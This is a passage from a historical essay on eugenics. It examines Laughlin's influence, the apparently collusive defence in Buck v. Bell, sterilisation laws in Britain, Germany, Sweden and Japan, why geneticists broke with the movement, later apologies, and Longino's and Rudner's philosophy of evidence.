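This affected how the committee received Herbert Jennings's challenge to Laughlin's figures. The committee gave Jennings very little time to speak. After Laughlin answered Jennings's written criticisms, it did not ask anyone independent to compare the criticisms with the answers. The House approved the 1924 immigration bill by 323 votes to 71.

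The bill would probably have passed without Laughlin. Congress had already set temporary quotas in 1921, and the main trade union federation wanted fewer immigrants competing for jobs. Laughlin's figures mattered more as a justification, because members could use them to present a preference for northern Europeans as a scientific finding.

### How Virginia chose Carrie Buck

In the 1910s Albert Priddy, the superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, was already sterilising women without clear legal authority. A 1916 law let him give treatment that would benefit patients, and he usually claimed that the women had pelvic disease. He sterilised Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie. In 1917 Willie's husband George, a working man who was trying to get another daughter released, wrote to ask Priddy what right he had to perform the operations, and Priddy threatened to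 have him arrested.

The Mallorys went to court. A jury accepted Priddy's claim of medical necessity, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed. Priddy spent the next few years trying to change it. He got his chance during a state budget crisis, when the governor and the hospital superintendents hoped that sterilised patients could leave the institutions and support themselves. Priddy's friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, drafted the bill, borrowing language from Laughlin's model law. It passed in March 1924 with only two votes against.

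Strode had written into the law the procedures that courts had found missing elsewhere. The superintendent had to petition his board, notify the patient and have a guardian appointed. The board had to hold a hearing, and the patient could appeal. But the law still applied only to people in institutions, and Strode warned the Colony's board that this could be a serious weakness. He advised it to get a ruling from the higher courts before anyone operated. The board chose Carrie Buck as the test case.

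Buck was eighteen. She had lived with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs, since she was about three, and had reached the sixth grade, where a teacher described her conduct and lessons as "very good". In the summer of 1923 she became pregnant. Buck said that Alice Dobbs's nephew had raped her. The Dobbses had her committed as feebleminded, and she entered the Colony in June 1924, after giving birth to her daughter, Vivian. Her mother, Emma, was already a patient there.

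The case therefore seemed to show hereditary defect in three generations. Priddy graded both women as "morons", and Carrie's pregnancy was treated as evidence of her deficiency.

### A trial with one side

The Colony hired Strode to defend the sterilisation order, and Buck's guardian hired Irving Whitehead to oppose it. Whitehead had been Strode's friend since boyhood and had sat on the Colony's first board, where he approved Priddy's requests to sterilise patients. The Colony had opened a building partly named after Whitehead two months before Buck arrived.

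At the trial in November 1924, Strode called several local witnesses, most of whom did not know Buck. One remembered her writing notes to boys at school. A social worker said that Vivian, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". Arthur Estabrook of the Eugenics Record Office, who had spent one day with the family, concluded that all three came from a defective strain, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. Laughlin, who had never met the Bucks, sent a written deposition describing them as belonging to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites", a phrase he had copied from a letter by Priddy.

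Whitehead called no witnesses. He could have called Buck's teachers to produce her school records. He could have questioned the Dobbses about the pregnancy and about their contradictory accounts of when they first noticed anything wrong with her. He could also have called scientists, since Raymond Pearl and Jennings both worked in nearby Baltimore and Jennings had been publicly attacking eugenic claims for a year. The local court ruled for the Colony. On appeal, Strode filed a 44-page brief and Whitehead filed one of barely eight pages. Virginia's highest court upheld the ruling in November 1925.

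### Holmes and the vaccination analogy

The US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one on 2 May 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote an opinion of a few paragraphs, which Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (May 2, 1927)* (1927) reprints. He first found that Virginia had followed the procedure scrupulously. For the facts, he relied on the legislature's statement that insanity and imbecility are often hereditary and on the lower court's finding that Buck would probably have defective children. He then argued that if the nation could ask its best citizens to die for it in war, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and ended with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

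The vaccination case was *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the court had upheld a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak. The analogy is weak. A vaccine protects both the recipient and the neighbours, and the danger from smallpox was well established and immediate. Virginia wanted to perform a permanent operation on someone who refused it, to prevent a harm that depended on an unproven theory of heredity. The analogy also came from eugenicists. Laughlin had suggested it in his 1922 book, and Strode adopted it.

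Holmes also dismissed the equal protection argument that had won Frank Osborn's case. He called it the "usual last resort" of constitutional lawyers and reasoned that a state may begin with the people it can reach. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons. Historians usually attribute his vote to his Catholicism, though that is a guess.

After a public outcry, Whitehead asked the court to rehear the case, writing for the first time that competent medical and sociological authorities disputed the benefits of sterilisation and that vaccination was no precedent for permanent mutilation. The court refused, and the Colony's new superintendent sterilised Buck on 19 October 1927.

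### What the archives showed

Commentators had long suspected that Buck's lawyer, Whitehead, defended her weakly. Lombardo concludes that he failed "because he intended to fail". Lombardo went through the private papers of Strode, the Colony's lawyer, as well as the minutes of the Colony's board and Buck's school records, and interviewed Buck a month before she died in 1983. The most damaging document is a board minute from December 1925. It records that Whitehead and Strode appeared together before the board, Buck's opponent in the case, and advised that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

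The minutes make collusion very hard to deny. The evidence for the rape is Buck's testimony decades later, though the Dobbses' haste to send her away is consistent with it. There is also strong evidence of her intelligence. She read a great deal as an adult, and Vivian made her school's honour roll before dying of an infection at eight.

Lombardo thinks a proper defence might have saved Buck and overturned the law. It might well have saved Buck, since a trial judge who had seen the school reports would have had trouble calling her feebleminded. It would have been less likely to overturn the law, because Holmes had no patience with the constitutional arguments and the Colony had other patients who would have made stronger test cases. But an appeal court works mostly from the trial record, and Whitehead made sure that this record contained nothing in Buck's favour. Aylward and colleagues credit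 geneticists' testimony with helping to win the case, but Lombardo's evidence suggests that the lack of opposing testimony mattered at least as much.

The ruling had an immediate effect. Encyclopedia Virginia counts 8,515 sterilisations in the United States from 1907 to 1927 and almost 28,000 in the next ten years, more than six times the earlier yearly rate. It also reports that seven states passed their first sterilisation law in that decade, while Lombardo counts twenty states that passed laws. Lombardo's count probably includes states that replaced an old law with one modelled on Virginia's.

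### *Skinner v. Oklahoma*

The Supreme Court heard another sterilisation case in 1942. Jack Skinner had been convicted of stealing chickens at nineteen and later of two armed robberies, and a 1935 Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilise people with three such convictions. Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* notes that about thirteen states had laws allowing the sterilisation of criminals by then. Unlike Buck, Skinner had lawyers who wanted to win, and fellow prisoners had helped raise money to fight the law.

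In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that let the state sterilise repeat offenders. The law exempted embezzlers, so a man could be sterilised for repeatedly stealing chickens but not for repeatedly embezzling from his employer. The justices found no reason to think that one kind of theft was hereditary and the other was not. They also called procreation a basic civil right, and later courts relied on this to protect other private decisions. But the *Skinner* ruling did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*, so states could still sterilise patients in institutions, and did so for decades.

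### Britain accepts confinement and refuses sterilisation

British eugenicists had an early success with the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let officials detain "feebleminded" people indefinitely. Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP from one of the families in Galton's first pedigrees, fought it almost alone. He thought the state should not lock up people who had committed no crime, and accused the eugenicists of wanting to breed the working class like cattle. He proposed more than a hundred amendments and kept the House of Commons debating them late into the night, but only three members voted against the final bill.

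An earlier version of the bill would have allowed officials to detain "defectives" specifically to stop them having children, but the government had already dropped that clause. Opposition had some effect on the bill's wording, but people detained in institutions that separated the sexes still could not have children.

In Britain, eugenic sterilisation needed a new law because, as The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* explains, the operation was illegal except for medical reasons, even when the patient asked for it. In July 1931 the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill that the Eugenics Society had helped prepare. The writer H. G. Wells and the bishop of Birmingham supported it, according to the Evening Post's *Mental Defective* (1931).

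Church's bill was much milder than Virginia's law. It required the agreement of the patient, a relative or guardian, the national Board of Control and a magistrate. But Hansard, the official record of debates, shows that Church told the House he considered it "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilisation of the unfit. He also said that sterilising all defectives might reduce them to "measurable quantities" in about a generation. Fisher, whose estimate the society had used, had never calculated a reduction close to that size.

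Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour member, replied that the apparent rise in mental deficiency came from better diagnosis and higher standards, and cited the American army tests in support. He blamed much of the problem on poverty, poor food and bad midwifery. He doubted that someone with the mind of a ten-year-old could consent to lifelong sterility, or that a guardian had any right to consent for them. He also asked why nobody proposed to sterilise Europe's royal families, some of which carried haemophilia.

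These were good objections, though some of his biology was nonsense. He also shared many of his opponents' fears. He warned that sterilised defectives would spread venereal disease and endanger women and children, and recommended segregating them instead. The House refused permission by 167 votes to 89.

Many trade unionists and leading Labour members voted against the bill, including George Lansbury, Ben Tillett and Will Thorne. Some Conservatives joined them. Catholics had a clear reason to oppose it, because the Pope had condemned eugenic sterilisation seven months earlier. Morgan's fellow teller in the vote, David Logan, was a Catholic from Liverpool. Some of the bill's supporters blamed its defeat on MPs' fear of religious voters. But Labour was divided, and Ellen Wilkinson, a prominent left-winger, voted for the bill along with the young Conservatives Anthony Eden and R. A. Butler.

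Geneticists had little to do with the defeat of the British sterilisation bill. Penrose was just beginning his survey at Colchester, so the best scientific evidence against the bill did not exist yet. In 1934 the government committee that dismissed Goddard's work still recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation, but no government acted on its advice. By then British opponents could point to Germany, a much more alarming example than California.

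### Germany and Sweden

German campaigners sought a sterilisation law throughout the 1920s but did not get one. In 1932 experts in Prussia drafted a bill that required consent, but it did not become law before the Nazis took power. By July 1933 the new regime had crushed the trade unions and banned the Social Democrats, and the Catholic Centre Party had dissolved itself. An emergency law let the cabinet legislate without parliament. On 14 July the cabinet adopted compulsory sterilisation over the objections of the Catholic vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, and outlawed every party except the Nazi Party. The government delayed publishing the sterilisation law until it had signed a treaty with the Vatican.

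The law required more procedure than most American statutes did. A doctor or the head of an institution applied to a hereditary health court of a judge, a public health doctor and a second doctor with knowledge of heredity. The court could hear witnesses and order examinations, and the patient could appeal to a higher court. But the courts sat in private and could decide only whether the person had one of the listed conditions and was likely to pass it on. They had no power to consider whether "congenital feeblemindedness" was a sound category or whether the state should sterilize people at all. They approved most applications, and the police could bring in people who refused to come.

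Sweden was a working democracy when it passed its sterilisation laws. Parliament passed the first in 1934 under a Social Democratic government, with support from other parties. It allowed people to be sterilised without consent if a mental illness or deficiency left them unable to give valid consent and they seemed unfit to raise children or likely to pass on the condition. A second law in 1941 added grounds for sterilisation, including an "asocial way of life", and let people who could consent apply for it.

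Sweden's National Board of Health usually decided each sterilisation case from written papers, though the 1934 law let two doctors decide together in some cases of feeblemindedness. The board checked the diagnosis, the stated reason and any signature the law required, but it had no good way to check whether the person had signed freely. Doctors and officials could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution, getting an abortion or marrying. The law did not permit physical force, but a patient who wanted to go home might have felt just as compelled by such a condition.

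### What went with refusal?

| Place and date | Decision on sterilisation | Organised labour | Catholic influence | Argument against | Free press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1918 | Court struck the law down | Little visible role | Strong in the state | A determined lawyer | Yes |
| Britain, 1931 | Parliament refused a voluntary bill | Mostly opposed | Strong in some Labour seats | An MP with a full chance to reply | Yes |
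| Virginia, 1924–1927 | Courts upheld a compulsory law | Little visible role | Weak | A lawyer working for the other side | Yes |
| Germany, 1933 | Cabinet imposed a compulsory law | Banned | Large minority, but its party had gone | Almost none in public | No |
| Sweden, 1934 and 1941 | Parliament passed both laws | In government and in favour | Almost none | Very little in parliament | Yes |

A free press did not guarantee that a country would reject eugenics. In Virginia, the newspaper in Buck's home town called Holmes's opinion "a genuine classic". Labour movements did not reliably oppose eugenics either. Many members of Britain's labour movement saw sterilisation as an attack on the poor, but in Sweden the movement's own party was building the welfare state and expected to control how doctors used the sterilisation law.

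Catholic opposition matches the outcomes better. By 1931, 28 American states had passed sterilisation laws, and in *Imbeciles* Cohen regards the Catholic Church as the main obstacle to more. Denmark, Norway and Finland, all mainly Lutheran, passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1935. But Connecticut had many Catholics and passed a law in 1909, while Texas, Tennessee and Kentucky had relatively few and never passed one. The Nordic countries also had similar welfare policies and watched one another, so they are not separate tests of the effect of religion.

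Real opposition may have mattered just as much. Staley and Hyacinth Morgan both wanted to argue the other side, had the chance to do so, and won. Whitehead had the same chance but did not want to take it. Still, a good lawyer could win a case without settling the question, since Iowa, Indiana and other states passed new laws after losing in court.

Five cases are too few to separate these causes, because the places differed in more than five ways. Eugenicists also had more chances to pass laws in some countries than in others. British campaigners had to persuade one parliament to legalise sterilisation. Americans could try 48 state legislatures and return after every defeat. If each state had independently had a one-in-ten chance of passing a law, the chance that at least one would do so would have been over 99 per cent. Once one state had a law, campaigners elsewhere could copy it and correct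 its mistakes.

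## Why did scientific support collapse, and what outlasted it?

By 1940 few leading geneticists in Britain or the United States would defend the eugenics movement in public, and the Carnegie Institution had closed the movement's main American office. But doctors continued to sterilise people for decades, and many scientists still hoped to improve human heredity.

| What ended | When |
|---|---|
| Most leading American geneticists' public support for the movement | about 1923 to 1935 |
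| Carnegie's funding of the Eugenics Record Office | 1939 |
| The title *Annals of Eugenics* | 1954 |
| The word "eugenics" in the name of the department at University College London | 1963 |
| The name of the American Eugenics Society | 1972 |
| North Carolina's eugenic sterilisation programme | 1974 |
| Sweden's law allowing sterilisation without consent | 1975 |
| Japan's Eugenic Protection Law | 1996 |

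### Did better genetics end it?

The most popular explanation among scientists is that eugenics lost its basis as genetics improved. Ludmerer gives a full version of this explanation, pointing to Penrose's work on the causes of feeblemindedness and to the calculations of how slowly selection removes recessive traits.

The timing of the scientific evidence does not match the loss of support very well. Heron exposed flaws in the American pedigrees in 1913, and Punnett published his discouraging calculation in 1917, but most leading geneticists said little until the mid-1920s. Penrose's survey came out in 1938, when many of them had already broken with the movement.

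Ludmerer's own evidence suggests that politics prompted biologists to break with the eugenics movement. In 1919 Edwin Conklin ridiculed the idea of inborn antagonism between European peoples without naming the movement. In late 1923 and early 1924, Jennings, Pearl and several other biologists began writing to one another about the immigration bill, and public attacks on the movement soon followed. Ludmerer concludes that they had social and political reasons for speaking out as well as scientific ones.

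Leslie Dunn suggested to Ludmerer in 1970 that East, Conklin and the zoologist Samuel Holmes remained cautious eugenicists because they never worked out the mathematics of selection. But Fisher, who understood that mathematics better than almost anyone, remained a eugenicist until he died.

Recent historians doubt the whole explanation. Aylward and colleagues call it a "comforting narrative", because geneticists used new findings to defend eugenics as well as to attack it. Donohue argues in *The Bare Replacement* that post-war advances strengthened eugenics by persuading geneticists that it finally had a scientific basis.

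In the 1960s, two geneticists drew opposite conclusions about eugenics from the same science. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a founder of modern evolutionary biology, stressed that populations need genetic variety. He inferred that a eugenic programme would have to be more skilful than the old ones and adjust how common different variants were. Michael Lerner pointed out in 1968 that everyone carries several harmful variants, so a programme that stopped all carriers from having children would end the human race.

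Advances in genetics discredited particular claims, such as the claim that a single gene caused feeblemindedness, and gave critics good arguments once they decided to speak. These advances do not explain why the critics spoke when they did.

### The Depression, the left and the Nazis

The Depression may explain part of the loss of scientific support, but Jennings, T. H. Morgan and Pearl had all published their criticisms before the crash of 1929. The Depression ruined people of every ancestry, and Ludmerer thinks this made it hard to argue that wealth was a sign of good heredity. That may be why Sinnott and Dunn dropped the eugenics chapter from their textbook. Yet the American Eugenics Society reached its largest membership, 1,260, in the 1930s, according to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023). Governments also had a stronger reason to cut the cost of institutions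 in hard times, and American states sterilised people much faster in the ten years after 1927 than before.

Criticism from left-wing biologists is a better explanation for the collapse in Britain, where Hogben and Haldane published their main attacks on eugenics in the 1930s. Fisher resigned from the Eugenics Society's council in 1941, complaining that its leaders ignored scientific advice and gave in to egalitarian critics, so he at least thought the left had won. But the left was divided over sterilisation. Haldane noted in 1938 that the National Council of Labour Women had recently passed a resolution in favour of sterilising "defectives".

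*Is routine prenatal screening and testing fundamentally incompatible with a commitment to reproductive choice?* quotes the historian Pauline Mazumdar, who adds that welfare and economic growth removed the "pauper class" that had worried British eugenicists. Sweden fits this theory poorly, because its government sterilised people while building a welfare state.

Nazi policy is an explanation that fits the timing of the final break in the United States. In spring 1933 the German government dismissed some 3,000 scholars for racial or political reasons. Pearl expected most of them to return to their posts within a year. The sterilisation law followed in July, and when American eugenicists praised it, geneticists such as Dunn began to see the American and German movements as alike. American geneticists were reacting to what the Nazis did to colleagues and patients several years before the Holocaust.

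Sterilisation after the war is hard to reconcile with the popular explanation that the Holocaust discredited eugenics. Eugenics Archive writes that American eugenic programmes continued until their association with Nazi eugenics discredited them. The American Society of Human Genetics writes that public support collapsed after the war, but it dates the start of the decline to the late 1930s, before Germany had begun to murder disabled patients. Resta and Paul reply, in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, that sterilisation continued after the war in both law and practice. Japan is an even harder case, because its parliament passed the Eugenic Protection Law after the war, and doctors sterilised far more people under it than the few hundred sterilised under the wartime law it replaced.

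### New people and new money

Retirements and funding explain much of what happened to institutions. Davenport retired in 1934 and Laughlin in 1939. In 1945 Penrose took over Fisher's chair in London with Haldane's support and against Fisher's wishes. Eugenics' bad reputation had discouraged research on human heredity in the 1930s, but Ludmerer finds that public fear of radiation after 1945 greatly helped that research. Human geneticists then needed eugenicists' money less.

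Generational change came much later in Germany because many researchers in racial hygiene resumed their careers after short interruptions. Krischel and colleagues find that by the 1980s people with a compromised past had little influence left in the field. But younger scientists did not always reject eugenics. Francis Crick, who was born in 1916 and helped discover the structure of DNA, wanted more control over reproduction than many of his elders did.

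The immigration bill and Nazi policy best explain why geneticists turned against the eugenics movement when they did. Their institutions followed through retirements and new funding. None of these causes ended sterilisation, and many of the critics still wanted to improve human heredity.

### The Geneticists' Manifesto of 1939

In summer 1939 the American news agency Science Service asked biologists how the world's population could be improved genetically. Muller drafted most of the answer. More than twenty biologists, including Haldane, Huxley, Hogben and Dobzhansky, signed it around the time of the international genetics congress in Edinburgh. Indiana University's library files it among Muller's papers as *Muller's Geneticists Manifesto with note and signatories* (1939). The agency's magazine ran the story on 26 August as *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists*, and *Nature*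 printed the text in September, after war had broken out.

The signatories accepted Muller and Haldane's argument that nobody could compare people's heredity fairly in an unequal society. They denied that any people or class had a monopoly on good genes. They also called for economic security for parents, help for working mothers and legal birth control, including voluntary sterilisation.

But they still wanted parents to choose deliberately which heredity to pass on, with the goals of better health, higher intelligence, and a temperament that favoured fellow feeling over personal success. They hoped that within a fairly small number of generations everyone might regard genius as a birthright. Galton's 1904 list had also included health, ability and a pleasant disposition.

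The manifesto therefore dropped compulsion and the ranking of races and classes but kept the eugenic aim. It also postponed the programme, perhaps indefinitely, because the signatories thought selection required equal conditions, which no country had.

### UNESCO's statements on race

After the war UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked scholars to summarize the scientific knowledge about race. A panel of mostly social scientists wrote the first statement, issued in July 1950. They called race more a social myth than a biological fact, and claimed that biology supported an ethic of universal brotherhood. Geneticists and physical anthropologists complained that the statement went beyond the evidence.

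UNESCO convened a second panel in 1951, and Dunn drafted its statement. The members kept race as a way of classifying populations, but found no basis for believing that groups differ in their inborn capacity for intellectual or emotional development. The American Society of Human Genetics credits the 1951 panel with concluding that race is a social construct, but that conclusion is closer to what the 1950 panel wrote.

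In 1952, UNESCO published scientists' comments on its second statement on race. Fisher wanted to reverse the statement's main finding. He argued that there was "a firm basis for believing" that human groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development, because they undoubtedly differ in a very large number of genes.

His conclusion does not follow. Two populations can differ in the frequency of thousands of genetic variants without differing in a particular ability, because many of the variants may not affect it and the effects of others may cancel out. To show an inborn difference, someone would have to separate the effects of heredity from those of schooling, health and wealth. Fisher had made much the same objection to a study of paupers in East London.

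Neither panel had set out to judge eugenics. According to Donohue, later eugenicists took advantage of this by presenting Nazi eugenics as a racial doctrine and their own version as modern genetics. Hans Nachtsheim, who had worked at the Berlin institute during the war, helped with UNESCO's work on race but also campaigned for a new eugenic sterilisation law in West Germany. In 1963 he still spoke of a duty to practise eugenics.

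### Penrose removes the word

Penrose found his title, Galton Professor of Eugenics, embarrassing and avoided notepaper with the department's name on it. In 1954 he renamed the journal he had inherited from Pearson and Fisher the *Annals of Human Genetics*, explaining that almost everything it now published was about human genetics.

The department took longer to rename, because administrators were horrified by the legal and financial complications of altering Galton's bequest. It became Human Genetics and Biometry in 1963. In 1961 Penrose was still complaining about the "stigma of eugenics", and *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) takes that phrase as its starting point.

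Aylward and colleagues think these changes mattered because they removed eugenics' most respectable place in British universities. Penrose had also shifted the work from pedigrees and surveys to medical and biological research.

Elsewhere, a new name could mean much less. The American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. Its former president Frederick Osborn explained that people would make eugenic changes for other reasons, and that the label would only get in the way. Ramsden argues that scientists used the word "eugenics" to separate bad science from their own. This helped protect their reputations without requiring them to give up the aim of eugenics.

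### What geneticists still wanted

American human geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948, partly to restore the credibility of their field. Nine of its presidents also served as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society, and three of them, Laurence Snyder, Clarence Oliver and Bentley Glass, did so while leading the geneticists' society. By then the eugenics society had moved away from claims about class and race, and Glass supported racial desegregation. Its officers didn't necessarily favour compulsory measures, but several of the geneticists' presidents did at some point. Franz Kallmann, for example, who had left Nazi Germany because of his Jewish ancestry, had proposed compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and for their healthy relatives.

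Muller, the society's first president, warned in his presidential address that harmful mutations were accumulating because medicine kept more people alive to have children. He wanted the 3 per cent of people with the heaviest load of these mutations to choose not to have children. In 1957 Curt Stern, then president, set up a fund with money from the banker C. M. Goethe. It supported about twenty students, who were meant to recognise that they carried "desirable genes" and try to father at least three children, the number Goethe called "the bare replacement".

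Eminent scientists still discussed such ideas freely in 1962, at a London conference on the future of man organised by the Ciba Foundation. Muller revived his proposal for insemination with sperm from outstanding men, and Huxley supported him. Crick said he did "not see why people should have the right to have children" and wondered whether a government could put a contraceptive in food and give the antidote only to people with a licence to have children.

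In the passage Donohue quotes, Haldane hoped that people with inherited abnormalities would come to think it wrong to have children, and would either use contraceptives in marriage or be sterilised before it. Haldane did not mention compulsion, though Donohue accuses him of advocating compulsory sterilisation there. Dobzhansky accepted compulsion more clearly in a book published the same year. He thought sterilisation or segregation was justified for people with serious hereditary defects who were not mentally competent to decide for themselves.

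None of the schemes discussed in London became policy. Donohue finds that the post-war geneticists he studied seem to have written without noticing what state health officials were doing at the time.

### Sterilisation after 1945

American states had sterilised at most about 36,500 people by 1937, and the eventual total was at least 60,000. So more than a third of the operations came after geneticists had turned against the movement.

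North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 people and was one of the few states to increase sterilisations after the war. Its law let welfare officials propose sterilising people who did not live in institutions. In the 1960s black women accounted for 60 per cent of the state's involuntary sterilisations. Some historians link this to officials' reluctance to pay welfare to black families and to hostility towards the civil rights movement. The physician Claude Nash Herndon, one of the nine presidents, advised the programme and performed some of the operations, so he at least knew what the state was doing.

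University departments in the Nordic countries changed their names in the 1950s, but *Race biology* notes that the sterilisation laws lasted about fifteen years longer. By then Nordic geneticists no longer supported the policy. Governments did not need their approval to keep laws that doctors and welfare officials found useful.

### Would the later consent rules have stopped it?

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of experimenting on prisoners and set out ten principles for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the subject's voluntary consent. But the code covers only experiments, which most eugenic sterilisations were not. The doctors who sterilised Carrie Buck were performing a standard operation under a court-approved policy.

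Ethics review has a similar limit. In 1966, the US Public Health Service began requiring committees to review the research it funded. Congress strengthened the system in 1974, after reporters revealed that the same agency had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated in a study at Tuskegee, Alabama.

Safeguards could fail even in research. In the 1970s, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested boys for an extra Y chromosome, which some people associated with crime. The researchers used blood left over from anaemia tests at a daycare centre where 95 per cent of the children were black, without asking the parents. After civil liberties lawyers complained, the researchers stopped for nearly two months and wrote better consent forms. The new forms still did not promise confidentiality, so a court could use the test results.

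The rules that addressed the problem most directly came after a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12, in 1973. Their mother could not read and had signed the form with an X. In 1974, a federal judge found that federal programmes were paying for the sterilisation of 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year, and that officials had pressured some of them by threatening to withdraw welfare benefits.

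By 1979 federal rules required sterilisation patients to be at least 21 and mentally competent, and normally to wait thirty days after signing a consent form. The rules also barred federal money for sterilising people in prisons and mental institutions, the groups to which most American eugenic laws had applied.

Such protection failed in California's prisons. The state had its own consent rules, and prison doctors needed approval from senior officials for each sterilisation. In 2013 the Center for Investigative Reporting found that doctors under contract to the prisons had sterilised nearly 150 women between 2006 and 2010 without the required approvals. Some women said that staff had pressed them to agree. One doctor defended the cost by comparing it with "what you save in welfare" on unwanted children, an argument close to the one eugenicists had made about asylums.

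The state auditor then examined 144 operations performed over eight years and found faults in the consent process in 39 of them. In 27 cases no doctor had signed to confirm that the woman was competent and understood the operation, and in 18 the waiting period might have been broken. Six cases had both faults. The auditor could use the forms to find these faults, but only after the operations. The prison staff who were expected to apply the approval rule had ignored it, and a prisoner who depended on them for her medical care could not easily refuse. California banned sterilisation for birth control in its prisons in 2014.

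### Apologies and self-investigations

The Carnegie Institution apologised in 2020, and University College London in 2021, after removing Galton's and Pearson's names from its buildings. The German society of human geneticists had already rejected eugenic uses of genetics in 1989, and in 2008 it acknowledged that human geneticists had incurred heavy guilt under the Nazis. Krischel and colleagues interviewed 29 human geneticists about this change. One had considered refusing a prize named after Nachtsheim, but accepted it and used the speech to criticise Nachtsheim. The society that gave the prize changed its name the following year.

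The American Society of Human Genetics published a report and an apology in 2023. A panel of thirteen, mostly geneticists and physicians, oversaw the research. The society found that it had never taken a strong stand against members who promoted eugenics. It had also kept quiet when the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued in 1969 that genes explained much of the difference in test scores between black and white Americans. Its committee on social issues disliked Jensen's methods but would not issue a statement because it "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". The committee could have said, without proving him wrong, that he had not proved his case.

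Resta and Paul welcomed the admission but criticised the history. Besides rejecting the claim that Nazi atrocities ended support for eugenics, they made three main objections:

- The society defined eugenics as an attempt to eliminate undesirable traits, which leaves out positive eugenics.
- It listed abortion among the policies that eugenicists promoted, although the American Eugenics Society's own catechism of 1926 called abortion murder.
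- It presented Muller only as a critic. In the same 1932 speech that the society quotes against eugenics, he called it "unquestionable" that "imbeciles" should be sterilised.

The third is the most serious. If a society sorts its past presidents into eugenicists and critics, its members may conclude that the critics rejected the aim of eugenics, when many of them shared it. Resta and Paul also point out that people still disagree about what counts as eugenics, so whether it ended depends partly on whether the word covers private choices such as prenatal testing or embryo selection.

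Critics attacked an article in the journal of Britain's Genetics Society as a defence of Fisher's eugenics. In February 2021, the society and the journal's editors invited Aylward and colleagues, three historians and a geneticist, to give an independent view. In their study, published in April 2026, they present Haldane as both a critic of eugenics and a eugenicist.

They also show that at least one member saw the danger of the society's silence before the 1934 vote. In 1930 Redcliffe Salaman wrote to *The Times* that geneticists had held themselves aloof from the Eugenics Society and that "retribution has overtaken us". Aylward and colleagues argue that the society is now secure enough to have a duty to oppose misuse of its science.

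Governments have acted more slowly than learned societies, though some have paid compensation. Sweden began in 1999, and in 2013 North Carolina became the first American state to set aside money for victims. California followed in 2021 and included women sterilised in its prisons.

Japan's government maintained for years that the operations had been legal at the time. In 2019 parliament offered each survivor 3.2 million yen, but only about 1,100 people had qualified by 2024. Victims who sued for more faced a rule that ended claims for damages after twenty years. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1948 law had been unconstitutional from the start, and that it would be grossly unjust to let the state rely on the time limit. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologised to victims in person two weeks later. In October parliament raised the payment to 15 million yen for each survivor,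 with 5 million for spouses and 2 million for people who had undergone abortions under the law.

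## Which warning signs would have told eugenics apart from sound science?

The institutions that apologised for eugenics had a century of hindsight. A useful test has to rely on what scientists could have known at the time. A geneticist in 1915 had never heard of Carrie Buck or the Colchester survey, but could read the journals, knew who ran the Eugenics Record Office and might have seen Heron's pamphlet. The test also has to accept sound science, since rejecting vaccination along with eugenics would have led to deaths from smallpox.

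### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino asks when a scientific community's agreement deserves to count as knowledge. Researchers always need background assumptions to connect their data to a theory. Goddard's pedigrees recorded that feeblemindedness ran in families, but they supported a theory of heredity only for readers who assumed that a shared home mattered little. People who hold the same assumption seldom notice it, so Longino relies on critics with other points of view to expose it. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets four conditions for such criticism to work:

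- Public venues: the community has recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Uptake: its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissent is not enough.
- Shared standards: critics, including outsiders, can appeal to public standards, which also limit the criticisms that the community has to answer.
- Equality of intellectual authority: agreement comes from argument among all relevant points of view, and not from political or economic power. This does not give everyone equal authority on every subject.

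Eugenics in 1915 did poorly on most of these. Heron could publish, but eugenicists edited the main journals on human heredity. The two schools shared some standards, but *The failure of a scientific critique* says Heron's appeal to them had "so little impact". Nobody asked the families in the pedigrees for their own account, and money from a railway magnate's widow helped to determine whose research continued.

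However, a community can meet each condition to varying degrees, and an admirer of Davenport could have cited his long reply to Heron as evidence of uptake of criticism. Longino's conditions also concern knowledge, and they don't specify how much of it a state needs before it operates on someone.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thought the strength required should depend on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". This is known as the argument from inductive risk.

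Heather Douglas later applied the argument to toxicologists who test whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in animals. They must choose a threshold of statistical significance. A lenient threshold leads to more false alarms and needless regulation that industry has to pay for, while a strict one leads them to miss more real effects, which harms public health. Douglas concludes that toxicologists should weigh these consequences when they choose the threshold.

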